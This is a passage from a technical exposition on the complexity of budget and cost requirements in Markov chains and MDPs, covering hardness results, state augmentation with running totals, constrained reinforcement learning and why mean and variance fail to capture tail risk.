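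| MDP with loops | EXPTIME-complete for combinations of limits; for a single budget, PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME | The policy plays a countdown game | Store the running total in the state |

**Chains without loops.** The hardness proof uses subset counting, as in the example above. The problem is to decide, given a list of numbers, a limit B and a number k, whether at least k subsets have a sum of at most B. Haase and Kiefer proved in a companion paper that this problem is PP-hard, and Laroussinie and Sproston had earlier shown how to turn it into a budget question about a chain. Before Haase and Kiefer's proof, people knew only that the budget question was NP-hard. PP-hardness is a much stronger result. By a theorem of Toda, a polynomial-time algorithm that could get the answer to any budget question in a single step could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity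 classes that starts with P and NP.

**Chains with loops.** PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the last result of an arithmetic circuit is positive. An arithmetic circuit is a list of instructions that starts from 0 and 1 and adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results. The problem is difficult because short circuits can produce enormous numbers. For example, adding 1 + 1 and then squaring the result 30 times takes 31 instructions and produces a number with more than a billion binary digits. No known polynomial-time algorithm always finds the sign of the difference between two such numbers.

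A Markov chain can do this arithmetic through its number of routes. If there are two routes from A to B and three from B to C, there are six from A to C, so putting two parts of a chain one after the other multiplies their numbers of routes. Branching into one part or the other adds them. To get an enormous number from a small chain, a run has to pass through the same parts many times, and the proof must single out the runs that do so in the right way. The accumulated cost makes this possible by counting the uses of each transition. Suppose transitions a, b and c cost 1001, 1010 and 1100. A total of 4121 is possible only if the run uses a once, b twice and c once. The last three digits count the uses of each transition, and the first counts all uses together, so ten uses of a don't give the same total as one use of b.

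With such costs, the probability that K equals a certain number T is the circuit's output divided by a known constant. The proof compares two outputs by choosing between two chains with a coin toss and checking whether K lies in certain ranges with probability at least one half. Describing these ranges takes a fixed number of inequalities, but more than one, so the PosSLP result covers combinations of limits, while the PP-hardness result holds even for a single budget.

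In 2015, Haase and Kiefer showed that the cost problem for chains with loops is in PSPACE. An algorithm can simulate the chain while remembering only the current state and total, and by an older theorem, any problem that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial memory is in PSPACE. In 2016, Haase and colleagues improved this bound to the counting hierarchy. The probability of a run depends on how often it uses each transition and not on their order, so runs with the same counts are equally likely and only need to be counted. The BEST theorem from graph theory gives their number as a product of factorials and a determinant. These numbers are too long to write down, but an algorithm in the counting hierarchy can compute any single digit of them. If PSPACE is strictly larger than the counting hierarchy, as most complexity theorists believe, the problem is not PSPACE-complete.

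In *Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains with Multi-Dimensional Costs*, Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey extend the method to several non-negative costs at once, such as money and time, and allow requirements that involve trade-offs between them. They report that a prototype can outperform the model checker PRISM.

When an MDP has no loops, an algorithm can recursively compute p(q, c), the highest probability of meeting the requirement from state q when the total cost so far is c. The equations are like those for the probability of reaching a bad state, except that a step to q′ at cost k leads to p(q′, c + k). The recursion is at most as deep as the number of states, so it needs little memory, though it may take exponential time.

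The hardness proof starts from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the next number on a list, and the first player wins if the numbers taken add up to exactly T. With the numbers 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 5, the first player takes the 3, waits to see whether her opponent takes the first 2, and takes the second 2 only if he didn't. Deciding whether the first player can always win, given any list and target, is PSPACE-complete. To turn the game into an MDP, Haase and Kiefer let the policy play for the first player and replace her opponent with coin flips. The first player can always win if and only if some policy hits T with probability 1, because such a policy must hit T for every sequence of flips.

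This settles the case where the requirement is an exact total. However, a policy that only has to stay within a single budget B would simply accumulate no cost. Haase and Kiefer therefore reward accumulating cost. Each unit of cost brings the same tiny chance that the run ends at once, within budget if the total so far doesn't exceed B, and any run that reaches the last state without ending this way goes over budget. The chance of success is roughly proportional to the total cost as long as that total doesn't exceed B, so the best policy aims for exactly B.

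An MDP needs such a game because its policy has to depend on the cost accumulated so far. If some policy that depends only on the state were always optimal, an algorithm could guess that policy and check the loop-free Markov chain it produces. The problem would then be in NP^PP, the class of problems an NP algorithm can solve if it can get answers to PP problems in a single step, and the counting hierarchy would collapse to a few levels, which hardly anyone expects.

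**MDPs with loops.** In a countdown game, two players move along the connections of a graph, and each connection adds a whole number to a shared total. One player tries to make the total exactly T, and the other tries to prevent it. Because the players can revisit parts of the graph, a game may last exponentially many moves. Deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete. Haase and Kiefer turn this into a cost problem that requires an exact total, which combines an upper and a lower limit. This is the strongest result in the table because it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm outright.

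### When the requirement has to hold with certainty

The countdown proof requires probability 1, so the hardness does not come from having to distinguish close probabilities. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) uses this version of the result, which states that, given an MDP and a number T, it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some policy makes the total exactly T with probability 1.

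According to *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020), polynomial time is enough to decide, for a single budget, whether the best probability of finishing within it is 1, or whether it is above 0. The smallest budget that is certain to suffice under every policy, if one exists, can also be computed in polynomial time. If a loop that costs something is possible, no budget is certain to suffice. Otherwise, the smallest such budget is the cost of the most expensive route. For the four claims above, this is 3 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 21 dollars. A shop that accepts a budget of 21 dollars therefore doesn't need to count subsets, but one that wants a budget of 10 dollars and accepts some risk does.

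Requiring certainty no longer makes the problem easy if the agent must also achieve something. In the *cost-utility problem*, each step adds to both a cost and a utility, and the question is whether some policy is certain to gain utility of at least U at a cost of at most C. Haase and Kiefer prove that this is EXPTIME-complete, by essentially the same proof as for exact totals. The exact-total problem is the special case in which every step adds the same amount to cost and utility and both limits are T. For an agent that settles claims, U could be the minimum value of valid claims settled and C the maximum amount paid out.

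### Guarantees that cover every policy

The results so far concern the designer's question of whether *some* policy meets the requirement. The universal cost problem asks whether *every* policy does. A policy that meets a requirement with probability less than τ violates it with probability more than 1 − τ, so the answer to the universal problem is "no" exactly when some policy meets the opposite requirement with probability more than 1 − τ. Haase and Kiefer use this to show that the universal problem is PSPACE-complete for MDPs without loops and EXPTIME-complete for MDPs in general.

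The single budget needs separate treatment, because the opposite of "at most B" is "more than B", which calls for a policy that pushes the total up instead of keeping it low. Haase and Kiefer adapt their proof to show that the universal problem is PSPACE-hard even for a single budget and a model without loops, so covering every policy doesn't make the computation easier.

### A single budget in an MDP with loops

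The table doesn't settle the case most likely to matter for a safety requirement, which is deciding whether the total stays below one limit in an MDP with loops. Haase and Kiefer noted in 2015 that this problem might be easier than EXPTIME-complete, and perhaps even in PSPACE. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2023) still listed it as open in its survey of related work. The journal version of April 2024 gives a lower bound of PSPACE-hardness and an upper bound of exponential time for a single inequality.

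*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) answers a closely related question. It considers an agent that wants to reach a target within H steps, where H is written in binary, and proves that deciding whether a given action is the best first move is EXPTIME-complete. If every step costs 1, reaching the target within H steps means staying within a budget of H, so this is a question about a single budget. Unlike Haase and Kiefer, the paper does not assume that the agent is certain to reach the target eventually. Its main theorem, on maximising expected reward over H steps, solved a problem that had been open since a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis.

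Finding the best first move is a different task from deciding whether the best probability is at least τ. If the limit is a 60-digit binary number, a run can take 10¹⁸ steps, and its probability can halve at every step. Exact probabilities can then have about as many digits as there are steps, and an algorithm choosing between two actions may have to compare two such numbers that differ only in the last digits. The threshold τ has only as many digits as are written in the input. Haase and Kiefer explain that the proof for MDPs without loops does not carry over because it would need a threshold with exponentially many digits. Balaji and colleagues also leave open the threshold version of their own problem, the question of whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward within H steps.

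For the safety of an agent, the unsettled part is the less important one, because both questions are at least PSPACE-hard.

The result of Balaji and colleagues also applies to bad states, because a guarantee for an agent that works indefinitely has to cover a limited period, and a limit on the number of steps is a budget. Deciding which first action is the most dangerous within H steps is therefore EXPTIME-complete if H is written in binary. The polynomial-time result for bad states covers runs without a time limit. It extends to limits that are not much larger than the model itself, because value iteration then needs only H rounds. A computer can handle a million rounds for models of moderate size, and the difficulty begins with limits too large to count up to.

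### Totals that can go down

All these results assume that costs are never negative. A shop may prefer to limit its net loss, which falls when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Suppose that at every step the shift ends with probability one half, and otherwise the shop loses or recovers one dollar with equal probability. The probability that the shop ends with a net loss of exactly zero is then 1/√3 (about 57.7%), which is irrational, whereas every such probability is rational when costs are non-negative. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* notes that irrational values are possible for chains once weights can be negative.

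In their work on multi-dimensional costs, Haase and colleagues could not say whether any algorithm solves the cost problem for chains with negative costs, even with a single cost. They can approximate the probability as closely as desired by ignoring runs above a certain length. In the example, about one run in a million lasts more than 20 steps, so ignoring those runs changes the probability by at most about one in a million.

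For MDPs, Piribauer and Baier show that an algorithm for deciding whether the best achievable probability exceeds a threshold would also solve the Positivity problem, a question in number theory that has been open for decades. In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed combination of the preceding ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the last two. The Positivity problem asks whether all terms of a given sequence of this kind are at least zero. Nobody knows an algorithm that decides this for every sequence, or a proof that none exists. Even for sequences where each term depends on the last six, an algorithm would entail a major breakthrough in number theory. Piribauer and Baier prove their result by building MDPs in which the best probability, as a function of the running total, follows a linear recurrence.

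When costs can be negative, it also matters when the limit applies, since a shop can be far over its limit at noon and back below it by the end of the shift. Piribauer and Baier show that the problem is also as hard as the Positivity problem when the total must stay within the limit throughout the run.

A safety requirement can avoid both difficulties by counting only outgoing payments. The net loss never exceeds the total payments so far, so the probability that total payments exceed B is an upper bound on the probability that the net loss ever exceeds B. The bound is loose for a shop that recovers most of its money, but the costs are non-negative again and the problem is decidable.

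## Putting the running total into the state, and how its numbers are written

The worst policy for a bad state needs only the current state to choose an action, while the worst policy for a budget also needs the cost so far. State augmentation removes this difference by including the running total in the state. Going over budget is then a bad state like any other, and the linear program for bad states gives its probability. Adding the total multiplies the size of the model by roughly the budget, so even a budget written with few digits can make the model very large.

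### The construction

Suppose all costs are non-negative whole numbers and there is a single budget B. The construction has four steps and is essentially the one Haase and Kiefer use to show that the cost problem can be solved in exponential time.

1. Pair every state q with every total c from 0 to B. The pair (q, c) means that the run is in state q and has cost c so far. Add one more state, "over budget".
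2. Start the run in (q₀, 0), where q₀ is the original starting state.
3. Wherever an action in the original model leads from q to q′ with probability p at cost k, let the same action lead from (q, c) to (q′, c + k) with probability p. If c + k is more than B, let it lead to "over budget" instead, where the run then stays.
4. Treat "over budget" as the only bad state and compute the highest probability of reaching it.

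The refund agent from the beginning pays 0, 20 or 60 dollars per request, so we can count in units of 20 dollars. Its budget of 100 dollars is then 5 units. This table gives the highest probability of going over budget, by request and by the amount already paid:

| Paid so far | At request 2 | At request 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 49% | 0 |
| $20 | 49% | 0 |
| $40 | not possible | 0 |
| $60 | 91% | 70% |
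| $80 | not possible | 70% |

We fill in the table from right to left. At request 3, an agent that has paid 60 dollars and verifies the claim goes over budget if the claim is valid, which has probability 0.7. At request 2 with 60 dollars paid, a valid claim takes the total to 120 dollars, and an invalid one leads to the 0.7 entry for request 3, so the probability of going over budget is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. At request 1, it is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.784, which matches the 78.4% we found earlier by counting valid claims.

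### Why the two probabilities agree

Any policy for the original model can make the same choices in the larger one, because the states and costs of a run so far determine its total at every step, and the totals determine the costs. Every history that is still within budget therefore has exactly one counterpart in the larger model. The two have the same probability, since both probabilities are products of the same factors.

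The total first exceeds B in the original model exactly when the counterpart in the larger model enters "over budget". Adding up the probabilities of all histories that end with such a step gives the same number in both models. The agent's later actions make no difference because the total can't decrease. Every policy for the larger model also gives a policy for the original one in the same way. The highest probability of exceeding B over all policies is therefore the same in both models, and so is the lowest.

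If every original state had its own over-budget copy, the number of states would be the original number times the B + 2 levels. Merging those copies into one state leaves slightly fewer. For the refund agent, merging gives 5 × 6 + 1 = 31 states, and a run can reach only 21 of them.

Requirements with several limits need only a small change. B becomes the largest number in the requirement, and the target becomes the set of final states whose totals satisfy the requirement. For the infusion pump that must deliver 20 to 50 units, the target is the set of final states with totals from 20 to 50.

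### Policies that read the total

In the larger model, some memoryless policy again attains the highest probability of reaching the bad state. Such a policy chooses its action based on the pair (q, c), so in the original model its choices can depend on the running total. It needs no other information about the past, because the order and timing of earlier costs don't affect what can still happen. In Haase and Kiefer's three-state example, the larger model has separate states for a first cost of 1 and a first cost of 3, so a memoryless policy can treat the two cases differently.

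A guarantee computed this way also covers agents that don't track their spending, because the maximum is taken over their policies too. The guarantee can be loose for these agents, as the 3/4 is in the three-state example.

### A billion dollars in 37 digits

Suppose a bank has a model of its payment agent with 1,000 states and wants to limit total payments to one billion dollars, or 10¹¹ cents. This budget takes 37 digits to write in binary, but the model with the running total in its state has 1,000 × (10¹¹ + 2) states, about 10¹⁴. A table with one 8-byte number per state would take 800 terabytes. Raising the budget to ten billion dollars adds three digits to the input and makes the table ten times larger.

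In unary encoding, a number n is written as n strokes. The bank's budget would then fill 25 million pages at 4,000 strokes each. The same algorithm would count as polynomial-time, because the input would be about as long as the list of levels. It would still take just as many steps, but we would be comparing that number with the length of a longer input.

The encoding matters little if the numbers are small. With a $500 limit counted in whole dollars, the same 1,000-state model grows to about 500,000 states, which an ordinary computer can handle.

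Because the total never goes down, the probabilities at total c depend only on those at totals between c and c plus the largest single cost. A program can therefore start at B and work downwards, storing only the most recently computed levels instead of the whole table. For the billion-dollar budget, if no single payment exceeds 1,000 dollars, it has to hold about 10⁸ numbers, which take less than a gigabyte. It still has to compute all 10¹⁴ numbers in the table, which takes about 28 hours at a billion per second. At that speed, a budget with 60 binary digits would take at least 18,000 years.

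### Pseudo-polynomial time and strong hardness

An algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the input and the size of the numbers in it. For polynomial time, the bound can depend on the numbers only through how many digits they have. State augmentation solves every version of the cost problem in pseudo-polynomial time, including the EXPTIME-complete one. That version is in P if the costs and limits are written in unary, even with the probabilities still in binary, so its hardness comes entirely from large costs and limits.

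A problem is strongly NP-hard if it remains NP-hard when restricted to instances whose numbers are at most polynomial in the input length. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm would solve such instances in polynomial time, so a strongly NP-hard problem has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP.

In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) study the problem of deciding whether some policy gives the same total reward on every run. The problem is NP-hard but has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm if the policy sees the running total, and it is strongly NP-hard if the policy sees only the current state and the time.

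The proof of strong hardness uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with three-part clauses can be made true. A clause is picked at random, and the policy picks one of its three parts. The policy receives +1 if the part has the form "x is true" and −1 if it has the form "x is false". The run then moves to a state for the variable x, where the policy chooses between +1 and −1, and the run ends. With a small probability the run instead ends at the start with a total of 0, so the total has to be 0 in every run.

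A policy that sees the running total can cancel it. Without the total, the policy must make the same choice for x whichever clause led there, which amounts to deciding whether x is true. A policy that sees only the state can therefore always reach 0 if and only if the formula can be made true. Every reward here is 0, 1 or −1, so writing the numbers in unary doesn't make the problem easier.

This matters for agents that handle each request without a record of earlier ones. Finding the best rule for such an agent can be strongly hard, meaning hard even when the numbers are small. If the agent can see its running total, the problem is hard only when the numbers are large.

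### A counter as a set of yes-or-no facts

Each digit of a 37-digit binary counter is a yes-or-no fact, and adding a cost changes some of these 37 facts by the rules of addition. A model with a budget in binary is therefore a short description of a very large state space, much like a model that describes servers by whether a backup exists and whether the tests have passed. Evaluating a fixed plan without loops is PP-complete under both kinds of description, which fits this comparison.

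"Has paid out more than a billion dollars" is a bad state in a model with 10¹⁴ states. Checking it takes time polynomial in the number of states, but with this many states the check is still hard. Under both definitions of catastrophe, the work grows with the number of distinct situations that affect the answer. A budget lets us describe those situations briefly, but it doesn't reduce their number.

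A counter is much more regular than 37 arbitrary facts, and algorithms can use this regularity. The level-by-level computation relies on the total never going down, and the counting-hierarchy bound for Markov chains relies on the order of the transitions being irrelevant. Special cases can therefore take less computation than the direct method, whose work grows with the number of situations. For MDPs with loops and combinations of limits, though, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every method takes exponential time on some instances.

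The number of situations also isn't always B + 2 per state. It can be much smaller or much larger than the budget suggests.

### Costs with a common factor

If the bank's agent pays only in multiples of 10,000 dollars, its total is always a multiple of 10,000 dollars too. We can then count in units of that size, and the billion-dollar budget has 100,001 levels instead of 10¹¹. This causes no rounding error, because if every cost is a multiple of g, the total is at most B exactly when the total divided by g is at most B/g rounded down to a whole number.

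A single 37-cent fee would leave one cent as the only common unit. But if the agent pays this fee at most once per run, it at most doubles the number of different totals that can occur, which is the number that matters.

McMahan and Zhu's *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the running total to the state to find the policy with the highest reward among those certain to stay within budget at every step. The algorithm starts from the initial state with a total of 0 and adds only the pairs of state and total that the agent can reach through actions that cannot break the budget. The planning method's running time is proportional to the cost diversity, which is the largest number of different totals at any one step. If each cost has at most k binary digits of precision and a run has H steps, the cost diversity is at most H · 2ᵏ⁺¹.

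In the experiment, an agent decides at each of 15 steps whether to take an item with a random cost between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute with a budget of 15. Almost any two sets of items have different total costs, so there can be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals. If every item cost 1, there would be only 16 possible totals with the same budget.

A small budget can therefore have many levels when costs are fractions. With costs of 1/3, 1/7 and 1/11 and a budget of 1, the common unit is 1/231, so the budget is 231 units. Aghighi and Bäckström, in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, prove a general version of this for planning without chance, where the aim is to reach a goal within a budget. If all costs are positive whole numbers, a budget of 1 allows only one action, so a computer can try every action. If costs can be fractions, the problem is NP-hard even with a budget of 1, because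 giving each action a cost of 1/k turns the budget into a limit of k actions. If actions can have zero cost, it is NP-hard even with a budget of 0.

Their construction also represents a cost in unary by replacing an action of cost c with a chain of c steps that the agent must complete without interruption. A 60-dollar refund, counted in cents, becomes a chain of 6,000 steps.

### A limit of ten actions

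A limit on how often something may happen is the easiest kind of budget to put into the state. Suppose the agent may delete at most ten files per run. Each deletion has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, so a model with 1,000 states grows to 11,001, which is 11 copies of the original states plus one failure state. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes this case as a stack of copies of the state space, one for each number of damage events the agent is still allowed. Each event moves the run down one copy, and an event in the last copy is a failure.

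The count is enough only if the limit applies to the whole run. Many services limit the number of actions within any period of 60 minutes. The agent must then know when it took its recent actions, because each one stops counting after an hour. If it can act at most once a minute, there are about 9 × 10¹⁰ ways to distribute up to ten actions over the last 60 minutes, almost as many as the levels in the bank's budget. If the count restarts every hour, the model needs only the count and the minute of the hour, which have 660 combinations within the limit. That rule is weaker, because the agent can take ten actions at the end of one hour and ten more at the start of the next.

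### Two budgets at once

With two budgets, the state has to include two totals, so the numbers of levels multiply. Two budgets of $500, each tracked in whole dollars, give about 250,000 combinations of totals for each original state.

Large numbers cause more difficulty with two budgets than with one. Deciding whether some policy is certain to stay within budget takes polynomial time for one budget, but McMahan and Zhu prove that it is NP-hard for two. For example, suppose an agent must charge each of four invoices, for 3, 5, 6 and 8 dollars, to one of two departments with a budget of 11 dollars each. The invoices total 22 dollars, so each department must pay exactly half. One can pay 3 and 8 and the other 5 and 6, but deciding whether an arbitrary list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete.

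For two budgets, the problem still has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. If the number of budgets grows, the problem can be hard even when the numbers are small. An agent with fifty single-use permissions has fifty budgets of 1, and the state must record which ones the agent has used, so there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. This is the state explosion of the bad-state formulation, and it occurs whether we describe the permissions as budgets or as facts.

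We can avoid the product if the requirement tolerates some risk, because the probability of breaking at least one budget is at most the sum of the probabilities of breaking each one. We can compute each of those probabilities in a separate model that tracks only that budget's total.

### Costs that the agent can recover

When refunds can lower the total, the construction needs changes at both ends of the range of totals. If the limit applies only at the end of the run, a total above B may later fall back to B or below, so we can no longer merge all the totals above B. If the limit applies throughout the run, we can still merge them. McMahan and Zhu's example is a car with a limited tank, where driving uses fuel and a filling station gives a negative cost. The car must never run out of fuel, so a run that has used too much has failed for good.

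The total can fall without limit, but when the number of steps is limited, a low enough total guarantees that the agent stays within budget. Suppose a shop's agent has 100 steps left and can pay at most 60 dollars per step. If its total is at least 6,000 dollars below the budget, it cannot go over, so we can merge all such cases into one safe state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a bound for the whole table. If each step changes the total by a whole number between −60 and 60, then after 1,000 steps the total lies between −60,000 and 60,000, so there are at most 120,001 levels.

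This count includes the length of the run. A time limit written in binary is another short number that stands for many levels. Without a time limit, there may be infinitely many levels, in which case the larger model is infinite and linear programming doesn't apply. The connection to the Positivity problem arises in these infinite models.

### Learning agents that observe their remaining budget

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually without a written model. Many methods for safe learning include the agent's remaining budget in the state. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) do this with a wrapper around the training environment that shows the agent what share of its budget is left. This share starts at 1 and falls with every cost. Once it is below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at each step instead of the usual feedback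 on its task. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. They also prove that, as the penalty grows, the best achievable value approaches that of agents that must never exceed the budget.

A neural network takes the remaining budget as one more input, so it needs no separate copy of the model for each budget level. This works if similar budgets call for similar actions, which is a reasonable assumption for most tasks. It fails in the instances used in the hardness proofs, where a one-dollar difference can change the best action.

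In a pendulum swing-up task, three standard learning algorithms stayed within the budget on every test run when given this extra input and the penalty. Methods that limit only the average cost went over budget on some runs. In a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget even with the extra input. Sootla and colleagues tested each policy on 100 runs, so a policy with no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

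They also removed the extra input to see what it contributed. Without it, the agent on a double pendulum became overcautious, left part of its budget unused and did worse at its task. The agent on a single pendulum did almost as well as before. The single pendulum test runs all started from nearly the same position, so at any given time they had nearly the same budget left. Storing the total helps only if runs can reach the same state with different totals.

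*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that the remaining budget is often a crucial input even when only the average cost is limited. Its method also adjusts the starting budget during training, which can reduce violations while the agent is still learning.

For an average limit, however, subtracting each cost from the budget can go wrong. Suppose the average cost may be at most 5 and a step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The step is allowed, but it leaves half of all runs with a remaining budget of −5, which rules out every action. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, note that an exact remaining budget can enforce an average limit in a deterministic environment but not in a random one. In the random case, their method tracks a different quantity and rules out every action whose lowest achievable expected future cost exceeds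 it.

The rule for updating the running total is known, which makes learning easier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses this for an agent that works indefinitely and whose costs can be positive or negative. Its algorithm stores the accumulated violation of the limit in the state, but still has to estimate only the transition probabilities of the original model. It keeps the total on a grid, which has about four billion points for a million steps. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of steps, which counts as efficient in theory, but a direct implementation would need more than 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations for a million steps.

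Agents driven by language models can read the remaining budget as text. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) give the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn, subtracting what each action uses. The budget limits generated text, calls to other programs or the number of turns, and they train a separate agent for each. The agent always has its exact budget, even if it has to guess much about its environment.

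The untrained models could read how much of the budget was left but still struggled to finish their tasks within it. Training with penalties for overspending substantially improved their results, including for budgets that had not occurred in training. A fixed penalty for any overspending generally led to the best compliance, while a penalty that grows smoothly with the amount of overspending most often led to the most tasks solved within budget. The trained agents stay within budget more often, but the training doesn't bound the probability that they exceed it. As the paper notes, an external program can enforce the limit, for instance by stopping the agent when the budget runs out.

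## Expected cost and variance as substitutes for the tail

The tail probability P(K > B) is hard to compute because it depends on how the totals are distributed on either side of the budget. The expected cost and the variance are easier to work with. The expected cost is the average total over many runs, and the variance is the average squared distance of a run's total from that average. Many safety methods limit one or both in place of the tail probability.

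### Why expected cost is easy

The expected cost of a run is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, even when later steps depend on earlier ones. What the agent has already spent is therefore a constant that doesn't affect the best next action, and one number per state is enough. If m(s) is the expected cost from state s until the end of the run, then for a fixed policy

m(s) = Σ p · (k + m(s′)),

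where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, with their probabilities p and costs k. A refund agent that always verifies pays 0.7 × 60 = 42 dollars per request on average, so m is 42 at request 3, 84 at request 2 and 126 at request 1.

We find the highest expected cost over all policies by taking the largest right-hand side wherever the agent has a choice and solving the resulting linear program, as for bad states. Taking the smallest gives the lowest expected cost. If every policy is certain to finish the run, this takes polynomial time, and a memoryless policy attains the optimum. The time stays polynomial when costs are written in binary, because a payment of a billion dollars is only a coefficient in an equation and doesn't add any states.

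Another version of the linear program can combine a goal with limits. Its unknowns x(s, a) are the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For each state, expected departures must equal expected arrivals, with one extra arrival counted for the starting state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these unknowns, so a limit on expected cost is one more linear inequality. A second limit adds a second inequality, whereas tracking a second budget in the state multiplies the number of budget levels.

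A policy may have to choose at random to make full use of a limit on expected cost. Suppose the refund agent handles a single request, the shop prefers verification, and the expected payment is limited to 30 dollars. Verifying costs 42 dollars on average and sending goodwill money costs 20, so the best policy verifies with probability 5/11 and sends goodwill money otherwise.

### The usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning

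Reinforcement learning researchers call this model a constrained MDP. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the most popular formulations and attributes this to the constraint having the same structure as the reward objective. An algorithm that can estimate expected rewards can estimate expected costs in the same way. Algorithms such as constrained policy optimization (CPO) build on this formulation, as does newer work such as *SGPC* (2026).

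A common training method puts a price λ on each unit of cost and lets the agent maximise reward minus λ times cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the rule for adjusting the price:

λ ← λ + α · (expected cost − limit),

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare. In the single-request example, suppose a verified refund is worth 33 dollars more to the shop than a goodwill payment. Verifying costs 22 dollars more, so the two actions tie at a price of 1.5. Below that price the agent always verifies and breaks the limit, and above it the agent never verifies. Only at the tie is the mixture with probability 5/11 among the best policies.

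Many of these constraints also discount future costs, so a cost incurred t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a payment 500 steps into the run counts for less than 1% of its value. An agent on a long run could therefore make large payments late in the run and still satisfy the constraint.

### Runs over budget, average within the limit

Even without discounting, a limit on average cost does little to constrain the cost of individual runs. Suppose the refund agent has three requests again, and the shop limits its expected payments to 100 dollars per shift. A policy of always verifying costs 126 dollars on average, and a policy of always sending goodwill money costs about 59. If the agent picks the first policy with probability 0.61 and the second otherwise, it meets the limit but still pays out more than 100 dollars in about 48% of shifts.

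*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes limits on the expected cost from limits on the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. One of its examples is an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery is empty. If the average trip needs slightly less than a full battery, the car meets the expected-cost limit, but the battery may still run out on nearly half the trips.

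Minimising the expected cost doesn't solve the problem either. Haase and Kiefer point out that someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. If walking always takes 20 minutes, and the bus trip takes 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, the bus averages 16 minutes. But someone with 25 minutes left is certain to arrive on time by walking and has a 20% chance of being late by bus.

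In their three-state example with a budget of 5, the lowest expected cost comes from always taking the sure cost. This table gives the mean and variance of the total for all four policies that don't randomise:

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Chance of staying within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the sure cost | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always the gamble | 5.5 | 7.25 | 1/2 |
| Sure cost after 1, gamble after 3 | 5.25 | 4.69 | 3/4 |
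| Gamble after 1, sure cost after 3 | 5.25 | 3.69 | 1/4 |

The policy most likely to stay within budget has a higher mean cost and a higher variance than the policy that always takes the sure cost. The last two policies have the same mean, and the one with the lower variance is the least likely of all to stay within budget. A designer who favored low mean and low variance, however the two were weighted, would therefore prefer the worst policy to the best one.

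### Equal mean and variance, different tails

The mean and variance together don't determine the tail probability. For example, one agent might cost 0 or 18 dollars per run with equal probability, while another costs 8 dollars with probability 81/82 and 90 dollars with probability 1/82. Both have a mean of 9 dollars, since (81 × 8 + 90)/82 = 9. Both also have a variance of 81, since the first agent's cost is always 9 dollars from the mean and the second agent's variance is (81 × 1² + 81²)/82 = 81.

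If the budget is 50 dollars, the first agent never exceeds it, and the second does in about one run in 82. If the budget is 10 dollars, the first agent exceeds it in half of all runs, and the second still does in about one in 82. So which agent is safer depends on the budget, but the mean and variance of their costs do not.

The rare loss can also be much larger. An agent that costs 900 dollars once in 9,802 runs and about 8.91 dollars otherwise still has the same mean and variance. The mean and variance give an upper bound on the tail probability, through inequalities such as Chebyshev's, but this bound is often far above the true value.

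*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that some formulations replace the expected cost with a risk measure such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of runs. The CVaR for the worst 5% of runs is 18 dollars for the first agent and 28 for the second, because all of the second agent's 90-dollar losses fall within its worst 5%. CVaR therefore differs between the two agents, but it is still an average and does not give the probability that a run costs more than 50 dollars.

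### Variance in a chain without choices

For a fixed policy, the variance takes polynomial time to compute. Let q(s) be the expected square of the cost that remains from state s. If the next step costs k and the rest costs R, the square of the total is k² + 2kR + R². Taking averages gives

q(s) = Σ p · (k² + 2k · m(s′) + q(s′)).

Once the means m are known, these are linear equations with one unknown per state. The variance from state s is then q(s) − m(s)².

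In the airport example, a passenger between the two stages of the longer check has an extra 5-minute screening with probability 0.2 and otherwise goes on to the final 10 minutes. This gives m = 0.2 × (5 + m) + 0.8 × 10, so m = 11.25, and q = 0.2 × (25 + 10 × 11.25 + q) + 0.8 × 100, so q is about 134.4. For a passenger who has just arrived, the same equations give a mean of 20.6 minutes and a variance of 4.3, so the standard deviation is about 2.1 minutes.

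If the waiting times followed a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation would determine every tail probability, and 99.999% of passengers would get through within 29.5 minutes. In fact, 2% take longer than that, 2,000 times as many as under a normal distribution. The time within which 99.999% get through is 50 minutes, about 14 standard deviations above the mean.

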